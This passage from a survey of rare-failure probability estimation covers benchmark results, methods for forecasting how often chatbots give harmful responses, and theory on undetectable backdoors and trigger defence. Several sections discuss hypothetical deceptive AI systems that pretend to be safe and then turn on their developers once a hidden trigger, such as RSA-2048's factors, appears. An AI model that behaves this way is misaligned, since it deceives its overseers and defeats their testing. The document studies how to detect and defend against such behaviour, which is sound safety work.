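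Like QLD, GA-AMLS starts with the final activation vectors from 65,536 random inputs. It takes a population of 2,000 of these vectors and makes 900 small moves to each one at every threshold. The gradient pulls the vectors back towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds push them towards the target.

GA-AMLS needs a probability distribution over activations, called a prior, to determine which ones are typical. Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations and then give each of the 512 coordinates an independent Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but makes extreme values more common. With the five degrees of freedom they chose, a coordinate exceeds 5 about once in 490 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million under a standard Gaussian.

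In a test on 12 tokens from hex, the hardest input distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a Gaussian prior. With the chosen prior, only one was, and with an even heavier-tailed prior, none were. The choice of prior made little difference on the colon and english distributions. GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would occur if activations followed the prior, so a poor prior gives a wrong answer however long the method runs.

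### The new order

The table gives the average losses over all eight input distributions, where lower is better.

| α | Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 225 | 456 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 443 | 453 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 707 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 670 | 7.9 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,500 | 2,020 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,550 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

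When the scoring rule penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS ranks first and QLD second, though they nearly tie on the two-layer model. ITGIS and MHIS take the last two places, with MHIS ahead of ITGIS only on the four-layer model. When the rule penalizes underestimates more (α = 2), QLD moves ahead of GA-AMLS. ITGIS is then third on the one-layer model, and MHIS is third on the two-layer and four-layer models.

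The averages fairly represent the individual results. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD on 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, and at α = 2, QLD won all 24. A search method had the lowest loss just once, when ITGIS narrowly beat GA-AMLS on icl with the two-layer model at α = 1.5.

Plots of the estimates against the true probabilities show why the methods rank in this order. ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but this is penalized only lightly at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are more scattered, and some are far too low. Rerunning GA-AMLS doesn't help much, because it makes nearly the same error on a given token each time.

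GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model because of the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had a loss of 66. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS had an average loss of 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

GA-AMLS also did relatively better on rarer events. Parulekar and Liu grouped the tokens by how often they appeared in the 4.3 billion runs used to estimate the true probabilities. For tokens that appeared 5 to 20 times, GA-AMLS had an average loss of 18 or 19 on every model at α = 1.5, while QLD's ranged from 95 to 139. For tokens that appeared more than 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two larger models. This trend is encouraging for estimating the probability of events too rare to sample, although the reference values are noisiest for the rarest group. GA-AMLS still did better than QLD on tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, where the noise is much smaller.

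### Why the search methods fell

Search fell from first to last because the fitted correction was removed, not because the scoring rule changed shape. At α = 2, the new loss is the Itakura–Saito loss with a tiny adjustment, yet the search methods do even worse there than at α = 1.5. Wu and Hilton got the same ranking from two quite different losses when they applied the correction. Parulekar and Liu's bug fix improved QLD but didn't affect ITGIS or MHIS, so it can't explain those two methods' enormous losses.

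Those losses depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for returning zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, returning zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, about 330 if it is 10⁻⁷ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. If the search methods had reported 10⁻⁹ whenever they found nothing, the last two losses would have been only 16 and 196. Parulekar and Liu tried values of ε across four orders of magnitude and found that the search methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew. At α = 1.5, the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD stayed the same for every value they tried.

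Neither way of handling zeros is quite fair. The fitted correction gives search a fallback value chosen using the true probabilities. Scoring the raw output treats "found nothing" as a claim that the event is impossible, which a sensible developer wouldn't make. A fallback value fixed before the test would avoid both problems, but it might put search above or below QLD depending on the value.

The raw losses are also poor in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS's best average loss is 17.3, the same as if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token would give a loss of about 4.6, again assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. At α = 2, assigning every event a probability of 1 would give a loss of about 15, lower than GA-AMLS's on all three models and QLD's on two of them.

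These comparisons are a little harsh. The guess of 10⁻⁷ relies on knowing the benchmark's range, and neither guess distinguishes rarer tokens from more common ones. A few very bad estimates can also spoil the average of a method that usually does well. But a developer with one raw estimate for one dangerous event can't tell whether it is one of the very bad ones.

### How much of a win is it for methods that don't need failing inputs?

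GA-AMLS is partly a search method. It looks for activations that produce the target, using a score that measures how close it is, so it benefits from the same partial progress that helped ITGIS and MHIS. Unlike them, it can work without finding a text that causes the failure, as a method motivated by the worst case must. However, the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. QLD has the same weakness. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking such estimates against real inputs and don't regard them as guarantees.

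GA-AMLS also used far more computation. On the two-layer model, it took a median of 408 seconds per token, about three times as long as MHIS and nearly six times as long as ITGIS. It performed nearly 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS. The methods ran the full model a similar amount, but GA-AMLS then did much more computation on the recorded activations. With 40 times the computation, MHIS might have found inputs for many of the tokens on which it returned zero. QLD's lead over search is more impressive because QLD used by far the least computation of the four methods.

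Parulekar and Liu kept the original small models and artificial inputs. They say no one has tested whether GA-AMLS's errors would look the same, or whether its prior would still fit, on modern-sized models.

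## Can rare failures of full-size models be estimated without finding many of them?

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the event was always a single next word, but a developer about to release a chatbot worries about whole responses, such as usable instructions for a crime. Another model usually has to read the finished text and judge whether it is harmful. Researchers have estimated how often models with billions of parameters give such responses, but mostly with methods that search for failures or extrapolate from ones already found.

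Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a request that a chatbot refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

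A tester can therefore fix the request and estimate how often the responses are harmful, or vary the request and ask how bad the worst one will be.

### Forecasting the worst request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst request using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method works as follows:

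1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 requests from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. For each request, measure the probability p that a single response shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. The highest of 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,000 request, the second highest as one in 500, and so on.
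5. Fit a straight line, extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The plot should be straight if the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that the maximum of a large sample tends towards under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect the Gumbel form, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

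Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Sampling enough responses to every request would have taken too much compute, so the team wrote one answer per substance in advance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. A single pass through the model gives this probability however small it is, which makes the ground truth very precise. But the probability doesn't include other responses that give the same information.

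The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A cruder method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

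A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real harm. The team sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted the ones that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, this version needs some failures to work. If fewer than ten requests had produced a failure after 100 responses each, the team sampled 500 responses per request instead.

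### How a small error in the slope grows

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the one-in-100 request has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 request has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Their scores are −2.91 and −2.63. The score rises by 0.288 while ln n rises by 2.303, so the slope is 0.125. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6, then 4.5.

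The table shows the forecast for the worst request if the slope is right, and if it is 20% too low or too high.

| Requests in deployment | Slope 0.10 | Slope 0.125 | Slope 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 130 |

The lowest and highest forecasts differ by a factor of three at 10,000 requests and nearly eight at a million. The gap is much wider for the number of requests needed before one of them works at least half the time. The three slopes give about 10 quadrillion, 25 trillion and 460 billion. At 2.5 billion requests a day, the figure Liu and colleagues cite for ChatGPT's total traffic, reaching that number could take anywhere from six months to 11,000 years.

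An error of 20% would not be unusual, because even if the tail has exactly the right shape, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten values has a standard error of about 30%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten values makes the forecasts sensitive to which requests are in the test set. They checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but their suggestion that the method would extend to billions of requests remains untested.

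### Sampling from a less safe stand-in

Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and apply importance sampling to the responses. They make a version of the model that gives harmful responses more often but otherwise writes much like the original. They sample from this version, have a judge model mark the harmful responses, and reweight those to estimate how often the original model would give them.

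The stand-in has to stay close to the original because each response's weight is a product of ratios, one for every token. If the original is 2% less likely than the stand-in to write each token of a 300-token response, the weight is about 0.002. If it is 2% more likely, the weight is about 380, and one such response can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore build a family of stand-ins and use a tenth of the requests to choose the one that should give the steadiest estimates.

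Estimates from 1,000 of the stand-in's responses generally agreed with a ground truth of 10,000 responses from the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around 10⁻⁴.

The ground truth can't support claims about much rarer failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 responses contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures when they compared the estimates. They also report a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, which no practical number of samples could confirm. A harmless-looking rewording of that request had an estimated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to what users will encounter.

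Liu and colleagues reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with their own, using 1,024 samples per run. Its average over five runs was off by 31% for disinformation requests, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Their own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. These failures were fairly common, with true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, so random sampling would have been a strong baseline. For disinformation, where the rate was 2.6%, the average of five random samples of 1,024 would have a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. The advantage of a stand-in should appear at lower rates, where the true rate is hardest to measure.

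### Mixing the safe and unsafe models

A 2026 forum post describes another way to use a less safe version of a model. At each token, the researchers blend its logits with the original model's, using a setting α that runs from 0 (only the less safe version) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α. When the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

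For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. The researchers used at most 100 responses at each setting, so a measured rate of 1% comes from a single failure. The final estimate may be 1,000 times lower than any rate they observed.

They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests, using 100,000 responses to each as ground truth. Among the requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, they tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending did this as well as random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test scored how well each method sorted the requests, so a method could do well even if all its probabilities were ten times too low. The importance sampling baseline also used the less safe version without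 the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

### Starting without any failures

Yang and colleagues point out that choosing a good stand-in requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the stand-in to increase a related signal that can be measured before any failure occurs. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing any delete command. A penalty keeps the stand-in close to the original model, and importance sampling reweights the stand-in's outputs to estimate how often the original would fail.

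The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most of them, the event was a chosen token appearing anywhere in the response. The true probability of such an event can be estimated unusually well, because the model's output gives the exact probability of the token at every position, so a response provides information even if the token never appears. If the chance is one in ten billion at each of 50 positions, that response contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the estimate. Even for the rarest events, with probabilities around 10⁻⁹, these reference estimates had standard errors of about 1%.

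The estimators used only whether the token had appeared. For tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is the best evidence so far that an estimator can start with no failures and still estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. But the training signal was the target token's own probability, and few real harms have such a direct signal to train on.

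The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also starts without failures. It resembles MHIS, but its random walk goes through whole responses instead of inputs. At each step, it cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write a new ending, favouring results with extreme scores.

They used an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were very hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million random samples, the walk reached stories that were orders of magnitude rarer than random sampling did. Many of these were long strings of repeated syllables, to which the model gave surprisingly high probabilities. However, there was no independent ground truth for stories this rare, and doubling the length of the walk changed some estimates by nearly 100%. When Yang and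 colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to much larger commercial models and reports estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from as few as 200 model calls. The behaviour measured was excessively long output, which suits splitting because length can be used directly as the score. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

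### Failures of a different kind

Each method makes up for the failures it lacks with an assumption about the ones nobody has seen.

| Method | Failures needed | Assumption about unseen failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, prewritten answer | None, but someone must write the answer | The worst requests continue the trend of the top ten |
| Jones and colleagues, sampled responses | At least ten requests that have produced one | The same |
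| Angell and colleagues | Harmful responses, which stand-ins can supply | The stand-in fails in all the ways the original does |
| Blending two models | Failures of the blends | The straight line continues to the original model |
| Yang and colleagues | None to begin with | The training signal is high for every kind of failure |
| Dorman and colleagues | None to begin with | The score changes gradually on the way to a failure |

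Suppose a model insults users in English once in a million responses and in French once in 100,000, and its less safe version insults users more often only in English. As the blend shifts toward the less safe version, English insults become common, and extending the fitted line back to the original model gives an estimate of one in a million. French insults stay too rare to observe at any blend, so the estimate misses them and is 11 times too low. Importance sampling from the less safe version would nearly always give the same wrong answer.

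Liu and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem on a small story-writing model. They built estimators for highly toxic stories, then widened the definition to include less toxic ones and reused the samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because its stand-in had concentrated on the original kind of story. Liu and colleagues' method samples every continuation from the original model, and the error of its best version stayed below 3%.

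Forecasts from the worst requests have the same weakness. In the worked example, the forecast worst case among 100,000 requests was 1 in 2,400. Suppose that one request in 100,000 contains a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave nine times out of ten. A test set of 1,000 would miss the trigger 99% of the time, and the line fitted to the ten highest scores would then be the same as if the trigger didn't exist.

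## When is search certain to fail, and does anything else work there?

A large enough test set would probably catch a one-in-100,000 trigger, but other failures would take more computation to find than any practical search could do. The clearest examples come from cryptography, because cryptographers design functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

### An output that search can't reach

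SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one letter scrambles the whole hash, so finding a text with a similar hash doesn't help you find one with the right hash. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a text with a given hash is to keep trying texts. In Wu and Hilton's version of the hash example, the model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and we can estimate the probability of a particular output by treating the hash as random.

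Suppose the rare event is that the first 30 bits of the hash match a given pattern. Each bit matches half the time, so the probability is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. With Wu and Hilton's budget of 2¹⁶ runs, a search has only about a 2⁻¹⁴ chance, or one in 16,384, of finding a match. Gradients don't improve those odds. If random sampling finds one match, its estimate of the probability will be 2⁻¹⁶, which is 16,384 times too high.

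The correct estimate requires no runs, but it assumes that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. Nobody has proved this, although cryptographers haven't found a pattern they can exploit. The estimate is only right on average. If the model accepts a trillion equally likely inputs, about 930 of them should match, and the true probability will typically be within a few percent of 2⁻³⁰. If it accepts only a million, there is a 99.9% chance that none match and the true probability is zero.

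### Combinations of rare conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example that looks more like a real catastrophe. The catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using roughly three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

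With three million runs, each condition will turn up only about three times, even if every run counts towards all three estimates, so the product of the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. With 300 million runs, the typical error falls to about 10%, and random sampling would still need vastly more runs.

However, random sampling fails on this example, but search might not. A search that can detect when an input meets one of the conditions could start from that input and look for one that also meets another, much as adaptive multilevel splitting does. Search is certain to fail only if inputs that meet all three conditions are infeasible to construct.

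The product is also accurate only if the events are independent. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears twice in 10,000 test prompts, so multiplying the three rates gives 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If one unkind prompt in ten had all three properties, the true probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.5 million times higher. Reading the model's weights might not reveal this correlation, because it comes from the people who write the prompts.

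Hilton describes a model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. This example is more realistic than the hash, but the case against search is weaker. Search is not certain to fail here, because a lucky or unusually careful forged newspaper could still trigger the misbehaviour. Hilton's alternative, randomising the details and examining the model's structure, also needs some luck, because at least one combination of details has to be convincing. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that such methods can beat sampling on realistic transformers.

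### Why a correct estimate may not reveal a trigger

The hash example shows that search can fail at estimating a probability. A developer worried about a hidden trigger has a different problem, which even a very good estimate may not solve.

Suppose model A misbehaves whenever the hash of its input equals a value stored in its weights. Only an attacker knows a text with that hash, and they can use it to make the model misbehave at any time. Model B has no such check. A random input triggers model A's check with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷. If both models also misbehave by accident once in a trillion inputs, an estimator of the misbehavior rate would need to be accurate to about 65 significant digits to tell them apart.

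Matolcsi discusses a version without an attacker, which he credits to Paul Christiano. An AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The system can check a proposed answer by multiplying, so testers can't fake one. Matolcsi expects that humanity will eventually have enough computing power to factor the number, and the system would then turn on its developers. A random guess at a factor would be right with probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Training the system to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe would be unlikely to change its plan, because the plan would add too little to that estimate to be distinguished from noise.

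The Alignment Research Center has a partial answer to this. A system that is only pretending to be safe will probably misbehave by mistake occasionally during testing. It would then have a higher probability of catastrophe than a safe system, and an estimate of that probability would only need to be accurate enough to show the difference. This could work on the 2032 model, which a good forgery might fool, but not on RSA-2048, because a wrong answer never passes the check.

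Hilton suggested defining the input distribution implicitly, by stating a condition that the inputs must meet. One example is the distribution of inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros, which is well defined even though nobody can produce a sample from it. If the condition were that the input's hash equals the value stored in model A, model A would misbehave with probability 1 and model B would still behave normally. An estimator that could reason about the check might work this out without producing an input. Importance sampling couldn't, and neither could QLD, which starts from random samples.

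Testers would still need to know which condition to state. If they can find the stored value in the weights and see what it does, they have practically found the backdoor already. They could ask about inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, but only if they had thought of RSA-2048. ARC concedes that a system might choose a puzzle its testers haven't considered, or rely on a prediction about the future that they couldn't make. Hilton said only that an estimation algorithm might be able to handle implicit distributions.

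### Backdoors that nobody can find

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

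Their first theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. If it holds, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that, without the company's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) This is true even if the algorithm can read the weights. Adversarial training therefore can't remove the backdoor by finding triggers and training on them.

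This theorem does not rule out methods that read the weights without looking for a failing input. The classifier must contain some mechanism for recognising the trigger, and the construction is not designed to hide it. An inspector might therefore detect the mechanism without being able to activate it. Goldwasser and colleagues think it plausible that the company could sometimes hide the mechanism as well.

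Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can hide a backdoor in some simple networks, even from someone who can see the weights. Their second theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are drawn at random and training adjusts only the output weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure, except that it draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography rests on the same kind of assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Yet the company can reverse the network's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. They proved a similar result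 for one-layer networks with ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different assumption.

Methods that read the weights fail against this backdoor as completely as search does. The backdoor also limits robustness certification. Since a small change to the input can reverse any decision of the backdoored network, a sound verifier must never certify that network as robust to changes of that size. But an efficient verifier can't tell the backdoored network from the honest one, so it must almost always refuse to certify the honest one too, even if that network is robust.

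The second theorem covers a much simpler network than the ones companies deploy. Developers usually train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive further training of the random weights, though they show that the company can make the first kind survive any amount of gradient descent. The second kind is also easy to copy, since the company activates it by adding the same secret pattern to every input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deeper networks that stay undetectable when the weights are public.

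The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the classifier's output over noisy copies of each input, as randomised smoothing does. If the noise is much larger than the company's change to the input, the change barely affects the average and the backdoor stops working. The averaged classifier stays accurate as long as the correct answers and the input distribution are smooth enough. But a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

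### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A developer doesn't have to find a trigger in advance if a monitor can recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, which is a random input from that distribution.
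3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest function on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the two functions, so that no defender could do better than random guessing.

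If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, written d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half, if that is larger. Suppose d is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion. The constants in the proof then give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

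The defender can win without searching for the trigger, by training several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's answers and checking whether most of them disagree with the function on the given input. The samples rarely include any of the changed answers, so the new models mostly learn the original behaviour.

In general, this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates that can express roughly the same functions as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent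 programs a scrambled version came from. The honest and backdoored circuits can then differ on a single input, and an efficient defender given the complete circuit and that input can hardly do better than chance at telling whether the circuit is backdoored.

### A case where reading the mechanism works

Christiano and colleagues also found that looking at the mechanism is enough for one class of functions, decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and then gives an answer. The defender flags any input that needs an unusually long series of questions.

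Trees with at most 1,000 leaves and inputs made of random bits show why this works. Each question halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf, so a leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in 2³⁰. The chance that an input reaches any leaf that deep is at most 1,000 ÷ 2³⁰, or about one in a million.

Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the honest one on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that follows the same path as the trigger through both trees will also get different answers from them. The two paths must have at least 60 questions in total, or such inputs would be too common. At least one path must therefore have 30 questions or more, and for a random trigger this is almost certainly the path through the backdoored tree. By flagging paths that long, the defender catches the trigger in the time it takes to run the tree once, and almost never flags an ordinary input.

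Decision trees are far easier to inspect than neural networks, though. Anyone can list a tree's leaves and write down an input that reaches each one, so search works here. The method may also be hard to extend to logic formulas, where a natural version would flag inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. Christiano and colleagues present a backdoored formula that this check would miss. It differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

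### Could such a trigger arise in practice?

The theorems assume a skilled attacker with a suitable way to insert the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that corrupting the training labels isn't enough. The attacker supplies examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger and relies on ordinary training to install the backdoor. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training can't install it.

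Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The result depends on the defender already having representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or rig the random numbers used in training.

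When a model learns to deceive its developers, no outside attacker is involved. Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for this case, but they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the looser sense that nobody can work out what it does.

The analogy also makes defense look too easy, because the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave based on its own reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives this as a reason to doubt that training new models on the suspect model's answers would help, since whatever made the first model deceptive might also make the new ones deceptive.

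### Is good estimation possible where it matters?

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good low probability estimation may be impossible in the cases that motivate it. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten words picked at random from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could end that way that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

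The theory gives some support to this view. ARC acknowledges that accurately estimating such probabilities is at least NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that always works probably doesn't exist. It hopes that rougher estimates will be good enough, and illustrates this with logic formulas made of clauses. Each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. Random values satisfy a clause seven times out of eight, so a simple estimate of the chance that they satisfy all C clauses in a formula is (7/8)ᶜ. In one of ARC's examples, with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67% and the true figure is 62.5%.

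Counting the solutions of a large formula is infeasible, but for a formula chosen at random, the average fraction of assignments that satisfy it is exactly (7/8)ᶜ. Training doesn't choose a model at random, however. It might have selected one whose formula has far more solutions than average, and the simple estimate would then be much too low.

ARC replies that the training process must have had the information it used to make that selection. A second process could run alongside training and record why each part of the model came to be as it is. An estimator would then use this record, which ARC calls an explanation, to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The explanation might be as large as the model and make no sense to a human reader. ARC expects that building it would take about as much computing as the training itself. This approach relies on a conjecture called the matching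 sampling principle, which ARC has started to test on much simpler networks.

Watching the training could help with some of the worst cases. The obfuscated circuit is secure only because its attacker keeps a key secret, and a defender who saw the key could easily recognise the trigger. But the backdoor in the one-layer network stays hidden even if the company hands over its random numbers, because the rigged numbers look random. The explanation would have to cover how the company generated them. A developer that trains its own models could arrange this, but the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or find some way to verify them.

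Access to training doesn't solve the problem of correlations in the outside world, such as the one between unkind and untrue prompts. ARC holds that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the explanation should include this. Otherwise, ARC doesn't think the estimator has to account for the correlation.

Matolcsi considers this a reasonable position, but doubts that it would produce useful estimates of everyday misbehaviour, since a model usually has no information about how often a given odd prompt will make it misbehave. After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the model does about the ten-word prompt. The standard is clearer for a model that is planning to turn on its developers, because the model may contain a forecast of when its signal will arrive. But extracting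 that forecast means getting a deceptive model to reveal it, which is the problem ARC was originally trying to solve.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about training a model to lower a rough estimate of its risk, using input distributions chosen to make that estimate high. The estimates wouldn't need to be accurate probabilities, and he thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be useful.

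## Do methods that read the weights beat sampling on random networks?

After activation extrapolation lost to search in 2024, the Alignment Research Center moved to much simpler problems. It had wanted methods that reason from a network's weights, but had no benchmark for judging when such a method was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the benchmark of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

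The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also started with untrained networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) explains that good methods for trained networks are hard to design, even when the networks are tiny. Every network has random weights before training, so ARC hopes to solve that case first and then work out how to adapt the method after each training step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case.

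The random networks contain no trigger or backdoor, and every random input gives some information about the average output. The baseline is also random sampling, not search. A method that beats sampling here saves computation, but it might still lose to an adversarial attack at finding a rare failure.

### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a network with weights θ takes two inputs, c and x, and outputs a number M_θ(c, x). We want the average output over random values of x for a given c. If we estimate it by averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random values of x, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

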